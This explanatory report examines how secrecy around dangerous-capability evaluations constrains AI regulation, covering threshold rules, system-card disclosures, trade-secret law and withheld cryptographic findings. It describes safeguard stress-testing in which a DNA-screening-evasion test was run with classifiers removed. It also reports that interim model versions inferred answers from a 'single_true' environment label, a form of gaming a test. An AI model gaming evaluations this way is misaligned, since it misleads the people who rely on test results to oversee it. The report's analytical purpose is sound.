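# How confidentiality of capability evidence limits what public AI risk frameworks can require

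## Capability evidence, public frameworks and the kinds of rule they can contain

Several governments have adopted laws or policies on the most capable AI models because these models might help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Anyone can read these public frameworks, which include laws, regulations, codes and official policies. Far fewer people can see the capability evidence, which is the test results, methods and records that show what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas. This evidence is held mostly by the companies that build the models and the few testers and officials who see it under agreed conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science written for governments, states that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for risks. A regulator can enforce a rule only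 on facts that it can establish, so the confidentiality of the evidence directly affects what a public rule can require.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause grave harm if misused. Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new model, M, could help an intruder. Its testers write 100 hacking tasks, such as finding the flaw in a server program, writing code that exploits it and taking control of the machine, and they keep the tasks off the internet. They first test a version of M without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and they switch off the filters that screen its answers. M solves 83 tasks. They then restore the safeguards and run the same tasks again, and M solves 6.

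The 83 is an estimate of what M can do. The 6 is an estimate of what a customer could get from it while the safeguards hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, but still at a fairly high rate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers who see only the commercial version can mistake its guardrails for the limit of its ability. Published tests often cover only ability or only safeguards. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 tasks built on known software flaws, was a response to this split between benchmarks that count solved tasks and benchmarks that count refusals. Neither kind deals well with a request that a defender and an attacker would word identically, such as a request for a short program proving that a flaw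 is real.

The exercise leaves behind much more than the two scores. Testers also have the tasks and their solutions, transcripts of everything M did, including working attack code, and their elicitation methods, which are the prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts used to draw out a model's full ability. A score means little without context, so ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government's industry department, asks evaluators to state what the test was for, which version and settings of the model they used, and how uncertain the result is.

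Developers hold most of this evidence. Some of it concerns systems that no outsider has had access to, because developers also have internal models more capable than anything on sale. Evaluators under contract hold the results they produce, but their time with a model can be short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo, an outside evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The remaining holders are security agencies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients of reports in their own fields than a single body that collects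 all reports.

### Three grounds for secrecy

The first ground for confidentiality is commercial value. Testing can reveal parts of the recipe for a leading model, which is worth a great deal to a rival. Charnock and colleagues mention log-probabilities, the figures a model assigns to each possible next word, from which a skilled tester can work out the model's size and architecture. An evaluator with several clients may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. The law can protect such information as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

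The risk of misuse is a different reason for confidentiality, because disclosure could hurt people who have no stake in the company. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attacks themselves are the evidence that the model can do this. Neither finding affected systems in use, and the company published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It had first shown them to the US government and industry partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Publishing an attack that worked on live systems would have been much harder to justify.

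A developer can waive its own trade secrets, but it cannot declassify information that the state has classified. Officials also withhold information by less formal means. The Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Executive Order 14409 goes further and classifies the threshold itself.

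These grounds cover different parts of the evidence. The danger of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the transcripts, which would help an attacker a good deal, but a weak reason to withhold M's score of 83, which would tell an attacker almost nothing. ISED makes a similar distinction. It says evaluators should withhold question sets on weapons and step-by-step methods for defeating safeguards, but still publish how they built and validated the test, perhaps with made-up sample questions. The commercial ground is strongest for architecture and training methods, and classification can cover anything a government chooses.

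### Four kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation sort rules by the stage at which they act on a firm. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish the planning, acting and output stages, and a regulator can intervene at any of them.

A design rule acts on the middle stage and specifies how a firm must build or operate. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which sets a standard for the statistical properties of the data used to train certain systems. Licensing, which requires a firm to get permission before it sells anything, is similar, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats both as prescriptive regulation.

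A rule on results specifies the outcome and lets the firm choose the method. For AI, the usual form is a capability threshold, a stated level of measured ability at which a duty or restriction begins. A hypothetical rule might bar developers from offering the public a model that solves more than 80 of 100 specified hacking tasks with its safeguards removed. Real thresholds appear in frontier AI frameworks, the protocols that developers write for their own handling of catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises a version of OpenAI's framework that reserves the level "Critical" for models that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and provides for a halt to further development until safeguards meet a matching standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that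 its Astra model had reached the company's own critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area.

A limit on a model's hacking score is less directly tied to harm than a limit on factory emissions, because the score concerns what someone might do with the model, while emissions are something the factory does. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, lists the distance between the required outcome and the regulator's real goal among the features that make rules based on results work differently from one another. A compute threshold is even further from harm because it measures what went into the model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers can now raise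 a model's ability by using more computation when it answers, which the training figure doesn't count.

Process duties govern how a firm plans. They require it to assess, document and report, but do not set the level of safety it must reach. Each American meat plant, for example, must identify the points in production where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set its own limit for each point, and keep records. Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

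Disclosure rules require a firm to share information with others. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. Coglianese and Lazer hesitate to call disclosure a separate kind of rule. They say it is the goal itself if lawmakers want an informed public, but a simple process duty if lawmakers want managers to notice their firm's effects on the world. Disclosure should still be treated separately when studying confidentiality, because disclosure rules conflict directly with secrecy. Statutes often combine different types of rule. The EU's compute threshold, for example, triggers a set of process duties.

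### What a threshold rule needs

Suppose a legislature adopts the invented limit of 80 tasks, and M's developer has its score of 83.

To comply with a threshold, a developer first has to know what it is. If the threshold is classified, officials can brief staff who hold security clearances. That may be enough for a large company with a government affairs office, but a developer outside the briefings still won't know the threshold. The same problem arises when officials withhold unclassified documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models by its deadline of 1 August 2026, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Secrecy can also cause problems before a threshold is set. To choose 80 rather than 60, lawmakers need to know roughly where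 danger starts, and much of the evidence on that is in developers' files.

The parties also need to agree on a measurement. Regulators and inspectors must be able to measure performance before they can hold anyone to a standard, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* observes, and this is difficult for AI even when nothing is confidential. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI with cars. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour in daily use from its benchmark score.

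Statistical noise also makes scores uncertain. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89. M's interval therefore includes 80, so whether M has broken the rule depends on whether the rule applies to the score or the interval. Developers make this worse when they keep their elicitation methods private, because a model that one company gets to 83 with a few prompts differs from one that another company gets to 83 after weeks of effort.

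Yet some secrecy improves measurement. Once test questions are public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on questions they have already seen. xAI's framework sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, which lets outsiders know the test but means later models may train on the questions. ISED would have evaluators withhold a large part of each test set, and suggests that impartial third parties hold it, which would keep those questions private while the method remained public.

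Someone must also be able to check the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which establishes whether a claim about it is true. To verify a developer's letter reporting a score of 78, officials would have to rerun the tasks or go through the records, and what they found would depend on their access. Given only the customer version of M, they would see a score of 6 and might conclude that the model was harmless. Charnock and colleagues call such a miss a false negative and argue that more time, more information and deeper access would make it rarer. Kolt and colleagues ask that whoever does the checking have secure information handling, technical competence, legal authority and independence. Compute thresholds also rely on developers' reports of training compute,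 and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for confirming those reports in any of the regimes it examined.

Last, people must be able to contest the finding. M's developer could lose a product launch over three tasks and will want to know whether they were scored correctly. If the tasks are classified, it may have no way to find out. The burden of proof, another of the features Coglianese uses to sort results rules, matters a great deal here. A developer that must prove its model is under the line has a motive to open its files to the regulator, but if the regulator must prove that the model is over the line, the developer benefits from withholding transcripts. Outsiders who want to dispute a finding of "safe" have less information. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the White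 House testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Evidence the public cannot see and evidence the regulator cannot see

Coglianese and Crum ask whether test results should go only to regulators or to everyone. There is precedent for withholding such information from the public. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to draw up plans to use less of them and have each plan certified by a state-authorised planner. The state treats the plans as proprietary, so neighbours never see them, and any pressure they might have applied is lost. Federal meat inspectors can review a plant's safety plan and all the records behind it, and take their own samples.

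A threshold rule can still work when capability evidence is hidden from the public but open to the regulator. If an inspector can see that model M scored 83 and can rerun the tasks, the agency can stop the release without the public knowing the details. But outsiders then cannot check the agency. Independent researchers cannot find mistakes in its test, and voters cannot tell whether a year without enforcement means that the models were safe or that the regulator was timid.

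When the regulator cannot see the evidence either, the threshold relies on developers to report their scores honestly. Nobody can contradict a developer that scores 83 and reports 78, and a developer that truthfully reports 83 is worse off for doing so. The state can then enforce only requirements it can check without the evidence, such as filing a document on time.

Many arrangements fall in between. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training and architecture to government alone, but share risk assessments and signs of dangerous capabilities with government, other developers and independent experts. They concede that the two categories overlap, because a new technique for making a model behave is both a safety measure and part of the product. Evidence held by government also does not always reach someone who can act on it. UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers, without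 a statutory mandate, so it could learn that M solves 83 of the 100 tasks and still have no legal power to hold back its release.

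## What developers publish about dangerous capabilities and why they withhold the rest

Most of what outsiders know about a model's dangerous abilities comes from its system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The card gives detailed results for both hacking and biology but handles the thresholds in the two areas quite differently.

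### Scores and thresholds in OpenAI's recent system cards

OpenAI publishes benchmark scores for hacking but defines its threshold in words, without numbers. Its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after weighing benchmark scores alongside the work of its own experts and tests by an outside firm, Irregular. Readers can follow OpenAI's reasoning but cannot tell what score would have kept Astra below Critical.

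Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out how programs function without seeing their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks with four attempts at each, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 targets that resemble software the company uses. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one. OpenAI reports this result by type of software but withholds the programs' names, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown and the company was still working through their disclosure.

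In biology, OpenAI sets a numerical "indicative threshold" for individual tests of Critical ability. Astra scored below the threshold on three such tests. OpenAI prepared a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the way a protein works (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
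| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together (error measure, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that each was difficult to choose. All three tests use unpublished experimental data, so outsiders cannot rerun them. They can see that 0.40 is well short of 0.60, but they have to trust OpenAI that 0.60 is a sensible warning threshold. It is also unclear what a pass would mean, because OpenAI says the coronavirus task, which concerns viruses as they exist in nature, is less relevant to real threats than the design problem it stands in for.

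OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates both Critical for cybersecurity and High, the level below, for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Some of the biology evidence again rests on private data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. Such a test is useful only for a short time, because the answers become public when the academics publish.

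### Results before and after safeguards

Publishing scores for a helpful-only version partly answers a complaint from the previous year. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Test methods also differed between companies, and the results were often too vague to guide policy. Bowen and colleagues want a legal duty to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, along with minimum standards for public disclosure, so their proposal doesn't depend on publishing everything.

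They argue that either set of results can mislead on its own, and a recent case supports this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests the biosecurity nonprofit ran in the weeks before the model's release. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the full commercial safeguards on, the model refused every request. But OpenAI also supplied a version without the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology, and that version refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

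Testing only the commercial version would have missed this weakness. The weakness mattered because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for customers it trusts.

An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than how much help a customer could get.

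### Vague commitments in developers' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the industry than OpenAI's two cards do. It grades what twelve companies promise in their frontier AI frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

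Results were weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that matters most for capability thresholds. Even the imaginary company would get only 39% there, compared with 75% in governance. Every real company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

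Secrecy explains little of this, because a company can state how much risk it will tolerate without revealing any test questions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing these risks may still be immature, and that some discretion may be pragmatic when so much is uncertain. Discretion is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to commit itself.

The grades are limited because they only record whether a framework contains a commitment, and a company can write a good commitment and then ignore it. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry. Broader ratings, such as FLI's AI Safety Index with its 33 indicators in six domains, examine the frameworks in less detail.

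### Rivals, attackers and spoiled tests

Developers have better grounds for withholding details of the tests themselves. How good those grounds are depends on what they withhold.

The worry that rivals will copy a developer applies mainly to methods. A competitor learns very little from the fact that Astra broke into 10 of 22 unnamed targets. It would learn more from OpenAI's elicitation methods, which may also improve a product. Developers still share some methods. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, another hacking benchmark, made mistakes when tracing the causes of flaws, so it built a better grader and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

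Commercial reasons for withholding evidence are also hard to separate from safety reasons. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, recommends keeping biology training data private because of misuse risks, "proprietary concerns" and unwanted attention. Any of these might be the real reason in a given case. The California and New York laws let developers redact what they publish, but someone would have to see the withheld material to judge whether the stated reason was true.

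Danger to the public is a stronger reason to withhold results, but how long the danger lasts varies by field. Describing a software flaw does much less harm once programmers have fixed it. The Forum suggests sharing a model's specific vulnerabilities more widely after the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A public rule that delayed publication could therefore work quite well for hacking results, but some biology results might have to stay secret indefinitely, because nobody can patch a method for making a virus more dangerous.

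Danger is a weak reason to withhold bare scores, such as the 69.8% that SecureBio reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards, at evading DNA checks. But the Forum worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report might give someone the idea of misusing a model. This risk is difficult to disprove and could justify withholding nearly anything, including a bare risk rating. OpenAI evidently didn't find it decisive, since before Astra's release it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity.

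The last common reason for secrecy is that published tests stop working. The GPT-6 Astra card gives an example. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described, then recalled a different one and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score, and it built a second version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

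Outsiders can't find the mistakes in private tests. In an older OpenAI biology test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that there was only one because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered this from transcripts and has retired the test. Keeping test questions private makes sense, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator or independent tester who can also keep them private, or withholding the scores from anyone.

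### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biology evaluations into three tiers according to who should see it. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and important vendors. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, "when appropriate", government agencies. The last column of the table marks entries whose tier can change depending on what the evaluation finds.

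| Tier | Information | What the Forum recommends | Depends on result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | State what the evaluation investigates | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field, and any sub-field in general terms | No |
| 1 | High-level methods | Give the type of test and, for benchmarks, one sample question without hazardous details | No |
| 1 | Methods for public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
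| 1 | Participants | Describe their expertise in biology and experience with the model | No |
| 1 | Models tested | Name them, unless this would point attackers to a poorly protected model | Yes |
| 1 | Sample tasks | Publish harmless ones only | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis method | Explain the calculations, but leave out details that specify dangerous abilities | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Give accuracy and risk levels, before and after safeguards | Yes |
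| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
| 1 | Limitations | Discuss bias, statistical power and how far the results generalise | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Share them with trusted contacts, and keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| 2 | Detailed methods | Share the research design, including sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| 2 | Detailed interpretation | Explain what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
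| 2 | Model enhancements | Share elicitation methods | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | Tell the people who need to act on them | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Keep the specifics private | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Share them only with developers, evaluators or security agencies that need them for a decision | No |

The level of disclosure can change for eight of the 18 entries, and it tends to fall as the danger grows. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. OpenAI went well beyond that minimum when it published detailed hacking scores for a model it had rated Critical.

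The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many thought they should, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put the methods in Tier 2. As a compromise, it suggests that developers publish how many hours they spent on elicitation and the general principles they followed, such as whether the model could use tools. This would help outsiders judge how far to trust a low score.

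ISED, the Canadian department, asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to treat anything they withhold as a deliberate exception. The Forum, by contrast, calls its approach precautionary and would share information more widely only with high confidence that no harm will follow, so an evaluator would need a reason to publish a doubtful item rather than a reason to withhold it.

Both documents recommend giving different audiences different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted actors (such as governments and oversight bodies), and developers, who need to know exactly what is wrong with a model to fix it. It would also let evaluators securely share methods for defeating safeguards with government testing institutes. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, a disclosure the Forum's list does not include. Neither document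 is binding, so developers can follow whichever advice they prefer.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Developers had an unusually strong security reason for secrecy in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name an affected algorithm and said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also restricted access to the findings and mentioned only one recipient, the US government, which advised them on what to disclose and when.

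The case for withholding is strong because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no software update can remove them. Users have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and aims to withstand quantum computers. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found and have every reason to hurry, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing a working attack before most users have switched could put many people at risk.

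Anthropic has been willing to publish when the risk was lower, as it did in July with its attacks on HAWK and a reduced version of AES. On 30 November it published findings about lattice-based cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption. The proposed attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems, according to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026).

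But withholding the details left the public without evidence to judge the threat. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. Bitcoin owners had a similar problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that secures Bitcoin transactions.

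Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. Defenders may need time to assess and respond to a discovery. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories.

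The government had wanted more than careful disclosure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared that China could steal the results. A pause helps if theft is the main danger, because it leaves less to steal, but it mostly leaves defenders less prepared if other countries would make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser's view also implies that secrecy can help only for a limited time, since the companies' silence won't stop someone else from finding the same weaknesses.

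The government's private role may extend beyond research. VandeHei's article, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is true, officials are already using capability evidence to restrict models, and the public cannot see their decisions.

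## Trade-secret law and the limits on compelled disclosure

Property law gives some support to a developer that withholds capability evidence for commercial reasons. American courts treat a trade secret as private property, so a government that publishes one may have to compensate its owner. But parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation may not qualify as trade secrets, and the law restricts publication far more than it restricts disclosure to a regulator.

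### The two-part test

The definition of a trade secret is worded differently in federal and state law, but *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reduces the test to whether information is secret and has commercial value because it is secret. Information that is already public fails the test, even if a company guards it carefully. Otherwise the definition is very broad and even covers knowledge of what does not work.

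The hypothetical model M solves 83 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards. Its developer can meet the secrecy requirement for anything it keeps in-house and shows to outsiders only under confidentiality agreements. The value requirement is harder to meet for some parts of the evaluation than for others.

The developer has a strong trade-secret claim to the task set because the tasks cost money to write, a rival could train or test its own models on them, and they become much less useful once they leak. Trade-secret law also protects compilations, so the set can be a secret even if some of the software flaws in it are public knowledge. But if an outside tester wrote the tasks, the secret would normally belong to the tester.

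A test method qualifies as a trade secret only if it contains something that competitors do not know. The general idea of putting a model in a simulated network and counting how many machines it breaks into does not qualify, because it is widely known. Elicitation methods are more likely to qualify because they are valuable in product development. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. The developer could then lawfully withhold the whole procedure, even if outsiders needed it to judge the result.

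The score itself has a much weaker claim to trade-secret protection. It does not help a rival match M, and developers often publish such figures themselves. M's developer might want to hide an alarming score to avoid bad publicity or new regulation, but that does not give the score commercial value that a competitor could capture. The claim is stronger before release, when rivals could learn from the score how far ahead the developer is.

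Hattingh argues that even the fact that a developer has achieved a capability could be a trade secret. This is plausible, since competitors who know that something is possible know where to spend their effort. However, the developer loses this claim once it announces the capability. When Anthropic and OpenAI revealed on 5 December that their models had found cryptographic weaknesses, they gave up any trade secret in that fact but kept whatever rights they had in their methods.

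Often nobody knows whether a trade-secret claim is valid until a court rules on it, and until then companies have a reason to claim too much. For example, a 2018 Oregon law requires drugmakers to report on their prices and costs. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to the federal appeals court ruling on the law, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). The drugmakers' association put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023.

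The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses nearly the same definition, including the requirement that whoever controls the information take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive leaves in place any EU or national rule that makes companies disclose trade secrets to the public or the authorities in the public interest. The UK adopted the directive's definition in regulations of 2018.

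### Why a state cannot simply order publication

If California ordered M's developer to post its tasks and methods online, the developer could sue on two constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment, which applies to the states through the Fourteenth, forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Hattingh thinks other objections are less likely to succeed, including the argument that federal trade-secret law overrides state disclosure rules. Drugmakers made that argument in Oregon and lost in the trial court.

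The law on government taking of trade secrets comes mainly from the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It could not sell a pesticide without registering it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required submitting such data. In 1978 Congress authorised the EPA to disclose health and safety data even if this revealed trade secrets, and to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's application. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

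The justices first held that Monsanto had property that could be taken, to the extent that Missouri law recognised its data as trade secrets. The owner of a trade secret has the right to exclude others from it, and that right ends when the information becomes public. Monsanto's ability to keep using the data itself did not change this, because the value of the property lay in the competitive advantage of being the only one to have it.

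The justices then asked whether disclosure would be a taking. Courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". Such expectations must rest on more than the owner's own hopes. Here the justices found the last factor so strong that it decided the question, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece of data.

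| Date of submission | What the law said about secrecy at the time | Would later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide statute did not say whether the EPA could disclose health and safety data | No, because nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the agency agreed that they were | Yes, if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
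| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit the data |

For its earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. The majority held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. It reasoned that pesticides had long attracted public concern and heavy regulation, so the industry should have realised that the government might publish the data. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point, and in the text published by the O'Connor Institute she calls herself "frankly puzzled" by the reasoning, since the industry was no less regulated after 1972, when the majority thought companies could expect secrecy.

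For data submitted from October 1978 onward, the justices described a bargain in which Monsanto gave up some secrecy in return for a registration that let it sell its product. They found this acceptable as long as the company knew the conditions and those conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

The Court held that the trial judge was wrong to bar the EPA from enforcing the disclosure provisions. Hattingh overstates this ruling in writing that the Court struck down part of the law. If the EPA's actions amounted to a taking, Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. The government could therefore disclose even data it had promised to protect, though it might have to compensate the owner.

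### Cigarette ingredients

A Massachusetts law tested the limits of *Monsanto* by requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients added to each brand of cigarette. The state could publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law would take the companies' property without compensation.

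Massachusetts had never promised to keep tobacco companies' recipes secret. As Hattingh recounts, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of secrecy from an American legal tradition that had let the companies keep their ingredients secret. That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning about Monsanto's oldest data, because tobacco had also worried the public for decades. The lead opinion treated the two industries differently partly because Monsanto had received a registration in exchange for its data, while the tobacco companies would have received only permission to keep selling a legal product. The judges in the majority did not all adopt the same reasoning, so the case is a less certain guide than its result suggests.

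An AI developer could argue that it is in the same position as Philip Morris, because it has always been free to keep its elicitation methods private and receives no registration in return for publishing a transparency report under California's SB 53. A state would answer that cigarette flavourings are mostly a matter of taste and branding, whereas an evaluation of M concerns a danger to people who never chose to use the product. But the state could not count on winning, since the court in the Massachusetts case was not much persuaded by the public-health argument.

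### Whether today's AI laws will restrict later ones

Hattingh extends the argument about expectations to the state AI bills of 2025, which let developers redact trade secrets however important the information might be to safety. SB 53 became law with such a clause. If developers get used to this protection, they could later argue that they had a reasonable expectation of keeping it, and a legislature that required them to publish more could face a stronger takings claim. Hattingh finds this ironic, since a report that motivated one of the bills criticised the tobacco industry's lack of transparency.

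*Monsanto* gives the argument some support. The confidentiality guarantee in that case came from an ordinary statute. Congress replaced it after six years, yet data submitted under it stayed protected. But the decision also limits the danger, because the new terms applied to everything Monsanto submitted afterwards. California could likewise pass a stricter law for future models, and their developers would know the terms before release.

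How much this helps depends on how long the evidence stays valuable. Scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of the first GPT-6 Astra, so an old promise to protect the earlier model's results would soon matter little. An elicitation method can stay valuable much longer. If a developer invents one in 2026 and still uses it in 2029, a new duty to publish it would destroy a secret that the company created under the old rules. This would resemble the tobacco case, which concerned established recipes.

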